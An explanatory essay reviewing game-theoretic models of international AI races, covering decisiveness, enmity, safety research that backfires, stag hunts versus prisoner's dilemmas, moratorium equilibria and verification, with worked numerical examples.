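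Emery-Xu and colleagues see this effect of decisiveness in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would take. Spending rose sharply, and the United States later went ahead with its first test despite the fears about the atmosphere. The case fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the United States had also entered the war by then and so had more reason to fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

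In Polborn's model, taking no precautions is the only equilibrium if the contest is decisive enough, however small the prize. This result depends on the chance of survival staying above some positive minimum even when developers take no precautions. Without that minimum, the proportional fall in the chance of survival could grow without limit as developers loosened their restrictions, and could outweigh any competitive advantage.

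How decisive the contest must be depends on the stakes. Suppose there are two developers, and loosening restrictions by 1% never reduces the chance of survival by more than 1% of its value. Polborn's condition then gives these thresholds for α, which measures decisiveness in that model.

| Gain from winning rather than losing, as a share of the gap between losing and catastrophe | α above which only recklessness is stable | Technological lead that then gives a 98% chance of winning |
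|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 402 | 1% |

Taking no precautions can therefore be an equilibrium even when the prize is tiny, but only if a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. When a small lead is less decisive, a more careful equilibrium may also exist. Polborn notes that developers would reach the best available equilibrium if they chose in turn instead of all at once.

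The results of Gan's model of competing AI labs also depend on how decisive the contest is. In the main calibration, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5, and labs devote 50% of their computing power to making AI more capable. If the contest is twice as decisive, they devote 95%, the most the model allows. If it is half as decisive, they devote 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

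The labs reach the 95% limit because each month of delay hurts them more when the contest is more decisive. In the main calibration, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. Doubling the decisiveness raises that threshold to about 0.158, and an extra month doesn't lower the hazard that much at any permitted level of research.

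## Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race: a rival's victory compared with catastrophe

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology and decide in each period whether to use what they have so far, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. The paper is a preliminary draft from November 2022. No later version seems to exist, and Dafoe does not list one among his selected publications online.

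### Waiting, partial deployment and full deployment

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. Full deployment means using the most capable version it can build. A state at level 2 can instead deploy partially by using the level 1 version, which it now understands better. A state at level 1 has only one version, so it must wait or deploy fully.

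A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or have no effect. At a given level of knowledge, a more capable version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. If the states deploy different versions, the stronger one takes effect first, and the weaker one takes effect only if the stronger one has no effect. If the race continues, each state may move up a level of knowledge before the next period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk, so the race ends safely once either state reaches that level.

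The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. Here e is enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe assume it lies between 0 and 1.

In their main example, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a 25% chance of moving up in each period. The level 1 version ends the race 50% of the time, by victory or disaster, and the level 2 version does so 95% of the time. Partial deployment has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The race can have several equilibria, and Stafford, Trager and Dafoe report the safest one. When e is 0.3, it depends on the risk of full deployment:

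- **Below about 17%**, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy fully at every stage.
- **Between about 17% and 20%**, the laggard can wait. The leader deploys partially, and both deploy fully if the laggard catches up.
- **Above about 20%**, the leader can wait too, and both deploy only partially if the laggard catches up.

The leader changes its behaviour at 20% even though partial deployment is no more dangerous than before. It now expects a tied race to be fairly safe, so it has less to fear from the laggard catching up and can wait for mastery.

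When e is 0.6, the cutoffs rise to about 31% and 34%, and the leader keeps deploying partially even above the higher one. Solving the model gives these chances that the race eventually ends in disaster:

| Risk of each full deployment | Total risk, e = 0.3 | Total risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

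If V is 1 and L is −1, an enmity of 0.3 corresponds to a shared loss of about 5.7, and an enmity of 0.6 to a loss of about 2.3. With a 25% risk from full deployment, the larger loss cuts the total risk from 27% to 4%.

### The loss at which both states can wait

A still larger loss can remove the risk completely. Suppose both states are at level 2 and both plan to wait for mastery. Each is equally likely to win, so each expects −e/2. Now suppose one of them tries a single partial deployment, which ends the race with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. It gains pe/2 from the chance to settle the race early, and it loses d. Waiting is therefore stable against partial deployment if pe is no more than 2d, which in terms of the original payoffs means

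D ≥ p(V − L)/(2d) − V.

In the example, p is 0.5 and d is 0.05. With V = 1 and L = −1, D must be at least 9. Full deployment must also be dangerous enough to deter both states, which means a risk of at least 9.5% when D is 9.

But both states can still be reckless at a D of 9. If full deployment has a 25% risk, two evenly matched states that expect each other to deploy fully will both do so unless D exceeds about 100. A state that switches to partial deployment for one period lowers the chance of disaster only from 26.3% to 25.6%, because its rival's more capable version takes effect first and usually ends the race. That reduction is so small that only an enormous loss would make the state give up its own chance of going first.

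The focus on the safest equilibrium therefore matters a lot. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on it. In their calculations, the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the incentive to trade safety for performance is moderate.

### When safer technology raises the total risk

Suppose e is 0.3 and researchers reduce the risk of full deployment from 25% to 15%. This would do no harm if the states kept waiting, but it makes full deployment worth the gamble, so the total risk rises from 4% to 16%. Reducing the risk of full deployment further, to 10%, still leaves a total risk of 11%. If e is 0.6, the states were already deploying fully when the risk was 25%, so the same reduction to 15% lowers the total risk from 27% to 16%.

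Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons. They write that major powers have held back from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and that a partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to go ahead while the remaining risk was still large. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful alternative safer.

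Making partial deployment safer can also make it harder for both states to wait. In the example, if its risk is halved from 5% to 2.5%, both can wait only when D is at least 19, up from 9.

This is not a general case against safety research, because the total risk jumps only where an improvement changes what states do, and a big enough improvement can outweigh that change. The model also leaves out any benefit of the technology beyond winning the race, so it gives no value to a safer product that people want.

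### The capable laggard

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival, because it cannot yet match the rival's performance safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, by contrast, the race is most dangerous when it is tied.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show this with a slower race, where each state has only a 1% chance of moving up in each period. Full deployment has an 11% risk of disaster and partial deployment a 1% risk. Suppose the level 1 version ends the race 14% of the time. A laggard that uses it has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. A level 2 state using a version with the same capability has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a 13% chance of winning.

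| Enmity | D, if V = 1 and L = −1 | Total risk with a laggard | Total risk when tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.7, the laggard waits, even though the leader will probably win. At 0.9 it gambles, because it would lose about 91% of the time if it waited, and it now regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster. The laggard switches from waiting to gambling at an enmity of about 0.79, or a D of about 1.5.

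A laggard with a much weaker technology would not gamble, since it would have almost no chance of winning. Helping such a laggard catch up may therefore make a race more dangerous, while helping a more capable one may make it safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe are wary of basing advice on this, and suggest reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk in the safest equilibrium.

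Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse another remedy, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The worry about laggards has some experimental support, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind.

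### When defeat is worse than catastrophe

Enmity exceeds 1 when L is below −D, the case that Armstrong and colleagues set aside. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe exclude it too, reasoning that leaders of rival states might each prefer the other's global dominance to the annihilation of both countries.

Take a state that is sure to lose if it waits. It considers a gamble with a probability w of safe victory and a probability c of catastrophe. Compared with waiting, the gamble changes its expected payoff by

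w(V − L) − c(D + L).

The danger of catastrophe normally counts against the gamble because D + L is positive, but it counts in favour if L is below −D, which makes D + L negative. With V = 1, L = −10 and D = 5, even a gamble with no chance of victory and a 90% chance of catastrophe raises the state's expected payoff from −10 to −5.5.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information, a team that dreads defeat this much will overtake the leader whenever it can, even if that means taking no precautions. The leader can then stay ahead only if its level of precaution is no greater than its lead. If V is 1, L is −10 and the lead is 0.25, the chance of catastrophe is 75% for every shared loss D up to 10. A larger D makes the leader more careful only above 10, and full precaution requires a D of 43.

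Mutual restraint is possible even between extreme enemies if restraint means that nobody builds the technology, because then nobody loses. But each developer needs to trust its rival far more. In the two-choice race at the start, with V = 100 and D = 1,000, a developer needs to be 68% sure of its rival's restraint when L is −60 and 99% sure when L is −2,000.

### Better dead than red

Many people claimed to hold such preferences during the Cold War. The slogan "better dead than red" meant that death was preferable to Communist rule. In a 1961 poll, 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism, according to Cold War Civil Defense's online exhibit *Better Dead Than Red*. Time reported a Gallup poll of Britons from the Berlin crisis in which only 21% preferred nuclear war, 31% would rather be Red than dead, and 48% refused to answer.

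These polls are weak evidence of enmity above 1. People who expect to survive a war can choose it over occupation without preferring death to occupation. That explanation works less well for the British, since only 3% of them thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. But Time called the question loaded, and a country that relies on nuclear deterrence has a reason to sound more willing to fight than it is.

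Some prominent people took the other side. *Christianity Today* cited a 1958 report that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee considered Communist domination preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. The American diplomat George Kennan also said it was better to be Red than dead. *Civil Defense* replies that the United States had so far avoided both.

The philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) likewise called it absurd to think that the only options were nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror might hold until both sides could disarm under proper controls. Another contributor to the same symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), rejected both slogans because it was pointless to choose while other courses remained open. In these models' terms, both writers hoped to stay at the outcome in which nobody wins and nobody dies.

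Yet Hook also gave a reason to set L very low. Occupied countries had resisted Hitler while other countries were still free. But Hook argued that a Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered a resistance movement, which would make defeat permanent. The same argument now appears in the debate about AI.

### How bad would losing be?

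The required loss depends heavily on the answer. In the main example above, with V = 1, both states can wait once D reaches 4 − 5L. If losing is no worse than nobody building the technology, L is 0 and D must be at least 4. If L is −10, D must be at least 54.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for a very low L in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi soldiers. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and if AI rapidly improved itself, a few months might be enough. The leader could find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons. Defeat could also last indefinitely, because a dictator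 with obedient robotic police and soldiers would no longer need to fear a coup or a rebellion.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring this much power. A state might dominate its rivals if its AI were far better than theirs, but a small lead might not be enough. Large leads may be hard to get, because rivals can copy or steal the leader's models, and a state facing permanent subjection might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. Very fast progress might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate.

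The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Aschenbrenner also thinks that China could easily steal American labs' secrets, and so wants to lock the labs down. The two sides disagree partly about whether that can work in time. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know what China's leaders would do with superintelligence, and allows that they might leave other countries alone, but argues that their record makes this too great a risk to take.

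None of this puts enmity above 1. Aschenbrenner fears self-destruction as well as defeat, and wants the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years so that it can spend some of that time on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, but it could be the greatest risk because it is more likely than catastrophe, even if catastrophe would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves suggest that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance.

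If defeat is as terrible as Aschenbrenner says, China would presumably dread an American victory too. A healthy American lead would then leave China as a capable laggard with high enmity, which is the dangerous case in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. China might also start a war. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for first strikes, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once American victory is certain, promising non-interference and a share of the benefits. If China believed the promise, its L would rise and it would have less reason to gamble.

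Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from racing alone because the winner might not dominate, but they leave the payoff from holding back alone at 0. That doubt also makes losing less terrible, so the payoff from holding back alone should be higher. If it rose above 1, their final value for mutual racing, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

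## RAND's two-choice game: from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

In 1950 two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, devised the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues, also at RAND, built a simple game to find out when the race to AGI has the same structure.

Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B, which correspond to V and L. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, where x is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c.

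### The threshold

Suppose the rival is careful. A country that is careful too expects (A + B)/2. If it accelerates, its chance of coming first rises by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so it gains

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

It also brings on the cost c, which it would otherwise have avoided. So it accelerates if c is below k and stays careful if c is above k.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country again gains k by accelerating, but this time it suffers c whether or not it accelerates. Because c cancels out of the comparison, the country accelerates however large c is.

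If c is below k, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and only mutual acceleration is stable. If c is above k, the game is a stag hunt and mutual care is also stable. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, k is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

| c | Accelerates alone | Both careful | Both accelerate | Careful alone | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Mutual acceleration |
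| 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | Both |
| 32 | 44 | 60 | 28 | 12 | Both |
| 160 | −84 | 60 | −100 | −116 | Both |
| 1,600 | −1,524 | 60 | −1,540 | −1,556 | Both |

In the last row, each country's payoff is 1,600 lower under mutual acceleration than under mutual care. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a country that switched to care on its own would lose another 16.

Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a comparison between the risks of acceleration and the advantage of being first, but mutual care can be stable even when the risks are smaller than that advantage. In the example, being first is worth 80 more than being second, and mutual care becomes stable when c passes 16. Even if a careful country had no chance against an accelerating one, k would be only 40, half the difference between first and second.

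In this model, the racing equilibrium disappears only if k is zero or negative. That could happen if coming second were at least as good as coming first, perhaps because the second country could copy the winner's work cheaply. It could also happen if careful countries usually won, for example because hasty ones had accidents that turned the public against AI. Abraham and colleagues mention both possibilities but think caution is unlikely to improve a country's chance of winning.

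The cancellation also depends on both countries losing c even when the careful one gets AGI first. If they lost c only when an accelerating country came first, a careful country could sometimes prevent the loss. In the example, a c above about 53 would then remove the racing equilibrium, much as a large enough loss does in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model.

### Converting the cost into a shared loss

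The cost c is an average, and Abraham and colleagues subtract it from the winner's prize without assuming that a catastrophe would destroy the prize. To find the matching shared loss D, suppose that acceleration by either country creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, in which case both countries receive −D instead of A or B.

A country that accelerates alone would expect 76 if there were no catastrophe, so it loses 76 + D if one occurs. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, mutual care is stable when 10% of that loss exceeds 16, so D must exceed 84. Mutual care can therefore be an equilibrium even if the catastrophe is slightly smaller than the prize. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, D would have to exceed 1,524.

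As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the harm of losing matters more than the prize. At a 10% risk, raising the prize by 1 raises the required D by 1.3, while making second place worse by 1 raises it by 2.3. D also cancels out here once the rival accelerates, and a country then gains 14.4 by accelerating, 90% of the original 16.

### Required trust

A larger loss does make it easier to reach the better equilibrium. Let q be the probability that the rival is careful. Accelerating gains a country k whatever the rival does, but adds the cost c only if the rival is careful. The expected gain from accelerating is therefore k − qc, and care is the better choice when

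q ≥ k/c.

This is the required trust. In the example, it is 80% when c is 20, 50% when c is 32 and 10% when c is 160. Doubling c halves the required trust, but it never reaches zero.

Once c passes 2k, a country does better by being careful even if it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or to accelerate. Game theorists then call mutual care the risk-dominant equilibrium. At a c of 20, both countries would prefer mutual care, but a country with no idea what its rival will do should accelerate. At a c of 160, it should be careful unless it is more than 90% sure that its rival will accelerate.

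Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the risks, and stress the need for a shared assessment. The formula shows how much disagreement a country can tolerate. Suppose it thinks there is a 15% chance that its rival estimates c to be below 16, in which case the rival will certainly accelerate. Its trust can then be at most 85%. That is enough if its own estimate of c is 160, but not if its estimate is 18, which requires trust of 89%.

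The calculation also assumes that the rival's decision doesn't depend on the country's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If a country's care made its rival 20 percentage points more likely to be careful than acceleration would, the country would need less confidence that its rival would respond with care. At a c of 20, the confidence needed would fall from 80% to 64%.

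### Repeating the choice

Abraham and colleagues also analyse a race that lasts for many rounds. Each round ends without AGI with probability p, and both countries then collect an interim return on the progress they have made so far. Let G be the return to each country when both are careful, and H the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual care is stable when

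((1 − p)/p)(k − c) < G − H.

This is the same as

c > k + (p/(1 − p))(H − G).

Here p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. The cost must now outweigh both everything a country would earn by accelerating in those rounds and its better chance of coming first.

If p is 0.9, there are nine such rounds on average. If accelerating alone earns 2 more per round than mutual care, the threshold for c rises from 16 to 34. If accelerating alone earns 2 less, perhaps because customers avoid unreliable products, mutual care is stable however small c is.

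Interim returns can also remove the racing equilibrium, which c cannot. In the example, a country whose rival accelerates does better by staying careful if care earns it at least about 1.8 more per round than accelerating would. Abraham and colleagues say that a country in any of their games will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to, but their payoffs for the repeated game allow this exception. The commercial value of safe products could therefore matter more than the size of the catastrophe to a country that expects its rival to accelerate.

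Countries can also respond to each other between rounds. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both are careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Leaving interim returns aside, a country that accelerates first has an advantage for only one round. AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that round, so the expected gain is 1.6 instead of 16, and the country is certain to bring on the cost c. Mutual care is now stable if c exceeds 1.6.

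The trust a country needs falls by the same factor. If the rival will either follow the grim trigger or accelerate from the start, a country facing a c of 20 needs to be only 8% sure that the rival will follow the trigger. The country loses little by testing the rival's intentions for one round. It loses more if acceleration takes longer to notice, a problem that Fudenberg and Koh study.

If c were below k and both countries knew which round would be the last, this arrangement would fail. Neither could punish acceleration in the final round, so both would accelerate then. That would leave neither with anything to lose by accelerating in the round before, and so on back to the start. The arrangement can hold in Abraham and colleagues' model because nobody knows when AGI will arrive. The model assumes that accelerating leaves the expected date unchanged and affects only who reaches AGI first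 and at what risk.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) is less optimistic about repeated play. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but each side's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology.

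In both papers, a shared danger can make cooperation possible. But Root includes pre-emptive strikes, and these point to a weakness in the grim trigger, which deters a country only if its rival will still be able to punish it.

### When restraint means building nothing

In Abraham and colleagues' game, somebody always builds AGI. In the game from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published in August 2026, both sides can pause instead, and mutual pausing is stable once the chance of catastrophe reaches

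V/(V + D).

This crossover probability is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. The essay uses it to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who wrote that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, while building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. But a country can be deterred without the threat of retaliation if it already expects to lose more than it gains by building.

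Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the contest is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good for the racers even if they are selfish.

The value of a rival's victory, L, does not affect the crossover, because a country that pauses cannot lose to a rival that has also paused. In Abraham and colleagues' game, a careful country still has a 50% chance of coming second to a careful rival, so a worse second place gives it more reason to accelerate. An agreement to build nothing would remove that reason.

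The essay correctly concludes that the fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the more a country fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will pause. With V = 1, D = 9 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, it must be 29% sure if L is 0, 44% sure if L is −1 and 71% sure if L is −5.

The crossover is also only the point at which a pause becomes possible. If the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10%, the crossover in this example, a country would have to be certain that its rival would pause too. At 15%, with L = −1 as the essay assumes, it would still have to be 63% sure.

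One reader of the essay questioned whether D is much larger than V. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost forever. If that made V three times D, the crossover would be 75%.

### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman also arrive at a stag hunt, but they start from the argument for racing. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

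An AI that could defeat a nuclear-armed rival could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. A rival that expected such a project would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have enough power to overturn democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both sides hold back, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. Their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The game matches their description only if the 2 goes to the side that races alone. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that is more than about 11% sure its rival will hold back.

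Katzke and Futerman say that the required probability falls as the gap between the two equilibria widens. This holds in Abraham and colleagues' game, where the gap is c and the required probability is k/c. But the required probability also depends on the payoff from holding back alone. If that payoff were −50 instead of 0, the required probability would be 86%, even though the gap would be the same. People who believe that superintelligence brings total military dominance have good reason to put the payoff from holding back alone very low.

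In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would therefore build superintelligence. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would not build it.

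A higher probability of catastrophe would reduce that figure. If the danger of war raised the total risk of racing from 10% to 30%, the government would need to be only 70% sure. A worse catastrophe would not reduce it, because in this example defeat is always as bad as catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends heavily on how likely racing is to end in war or loss of control, even though they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

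### Is verification the real obstacle?

Even with these payoffs, the countries could still race if neither can see what the other is doing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could block even a moratorium that was in every state's interest. Abraham and colleagues say that countries could act on a shared interest in cooperation only if they had robust ways to share information and check each other's commitments.

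Verification and the size of the loss can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a country initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is careful. Inspectors then look for signs of acceleration and find none. If they never raise a false alarm, the table shows how reliably they must detect acceleration before the country should be careful too.

| c | Required trust | Detection rate needed |
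|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 89% |
| 32 | 50% | 57% |
| 160 | 10% | No inspection needed |

If c is below 16, inspections alone achieve nothing in the one-shot game, because a country would accelerate even if it knew its rival was careful. They could still help in the repeated game, where a country that detects acceleration can respond to it. The sceptic is right about losses just above the threshold, where the outcome depends almost entirely on verification. If the loss is very large, weak verification may be enough.

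Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification need not be perfect, and see political will as the larger barrier. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have pointed out that arms control inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is easier to solve for superintelligence, because training one would currently take enormous data centres that other states could observe from outside, and states could keep these separate from the computers their armed forces use.

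They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, since progress in one could make up for limits on another. Algorithms are especially difficult to cover because a research team can improve them without building anything a satellite could see.

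*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, and concludes that states could verify many of them without speculative new technology. It adds that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would require major investment. A Lawfare article that builds on these findings calls verification possible but not trivial, because the industry is large and the technology is complex. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that rival states could quickly add to their existing data centres.

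*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner on a harder problem. He argues that "breakout" would be too easy, meaning that a country could abandon an agreement and reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. In Abraham and colleagues' game, this amounts to a low x. If a careful country had no chance against one that broke out, k would rise from 16 to 40.

If c is 160, easy breakout would raise the required trust from 10% to 25%, which good verification might still provide. If c is 32, easy breakout would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would break out even if inspectors had just assured it that its rival was complying.

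## The moratorium model: a loss large enough to make pausing the only equilibrium

In Abraham and colleagues' game, a state whose rival accelerates will usually do better by accelerating too, however large the loss. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues find in a model from May 2026 that if a catastrophe is bad enough, a state should hold back even when it is certain that its rival is racing. Mutual restraint is then the only equilibrium, and neither state has to trust the other.

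The model is a reply to critics of a proposed ban. In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Critics answered that a state that stopped would let its rival win. The institute published the statement, and two of Roussel's co-authors work there.

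### The model

A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause, and one of them always wins. The winner's superintelligence is safe if the winner paused, but there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Once the winner is known, the loser's choice does not affect the risk.

Each state values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − W, and loses C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, the states don't mind who wins, and if W is 1, the winner takes everything.

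If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp is the exponential function, Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability and σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. A state that races against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to its capability, because the safety it gives up turns into speed.

The parameter σ measures how much luck matters in the race. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their model one state always wins. σ is the inverse of m, the decisiveness of the race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

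### Two thresholds for each state

Let p be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, p_R its chance when it alone races, and p_S its chance when it alone pauses.

Suppose that the rival pauses. Racing wins the state an extra p_R − p of the time, and each extra victory is worth W more than a defeat. But 15% of all its victories now end in catastrophe, and each of those leaves it 1 + C worse off than a safe victory would. It should pause if

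C ≥ W(p_R − p)/(0.15p_R) − 1.

Now suppose that the rival races. By pausing, the state gives up p − p_S of its victories, each of which would have been worth 0.85W more on average than a victory for the racing rival. In return, the victories it still achieves are all safe. It should pause if

C ≥ 0.85W(p − p_S)/(0.15p_S) − 1.

If two states are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and only one of them races, it wins 82% of the time and the state that pauses wins 18% of the time.

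| Rival's choice | Own choice | Chance of own safe victory | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Pause | Race | 69.5% | 12.26% |
| Race | Pause | 18.2% | 12.26% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

Against a pausing rival, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to the chance of a safe victory and 12.26 points to the chance of catastrophe, so pausing is better once C exceeds 19.5/12.26, or about 1.6. Against a racing rival, racing adds 24.3 points to the chance of a safe victory but only 2.74 points to the chance of catastrophe, so pausing is better only once C exceeds about 8.9.

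Below 1.6, only mutual racing is stable. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and above 8.9 only mutual pausing is. If σ is 0.2, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

In the middle range, the required trust falls quickly as the loss, C, grows. When σ is 0.1 and C is 2, a state needs to be 79% sure that its rival will pause. This falls to 20% when C is 5 and 3% when C is 8. The required trust reaches zero when C is 8.9, but it never reaches zero in Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game.

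C equals the shared loss D only if V is 1 and a rival's safe victory is no worse than nobody building the technology. More generally, when W is 1, D = C(V − L) − L. With V = 1 and L = −1, the cutoffs of 1.6 and 8.9 for C correspond to shared losses of about 4.2 and 18.7. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 has the opposite effect, reducing the cutoffs for C to 0.8 and 5.9.

Mutual pausing is stable in the model when neither state can gain by racing alone, which doesn't require the expected payoff of racing to be negative. It is already stable at a C of 1.6, where a state that raced alone would still expect a payoff of about 0.5. And when C is between 2.8 and 8.9, two racing states both expect negative payoffs, yet neither can gain by pausing alone. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is therefore not quite right that a moratorium becomes stable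 because the expected payoff of racing turns negative. Its more modest claim, that self-interest doesn't always rule out a moratorium, does follow from the model.

### Why restraint works against a racer

A state that pauses may still win, and its victory would then be safe instead of carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk even against a reckless rival. In models such as Tan's, where one side's restraint leaves the risk unchanged, the loss cancels out when a state compares pausing with racing.

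The effect depends on how often a pausing state wins. The next table keeps the states equal and W at 1.

| σ | Chance that a pausing state beats a racer | Mutual pausing is stable from | Only pausing is stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06% | 2.3 | 5,100 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 2.2 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

As luck disappears from the race, the first threshold changes little but the second rises enormously. This is because, when speed almost guarantees victory, a state that pauses while its rival races has almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe.

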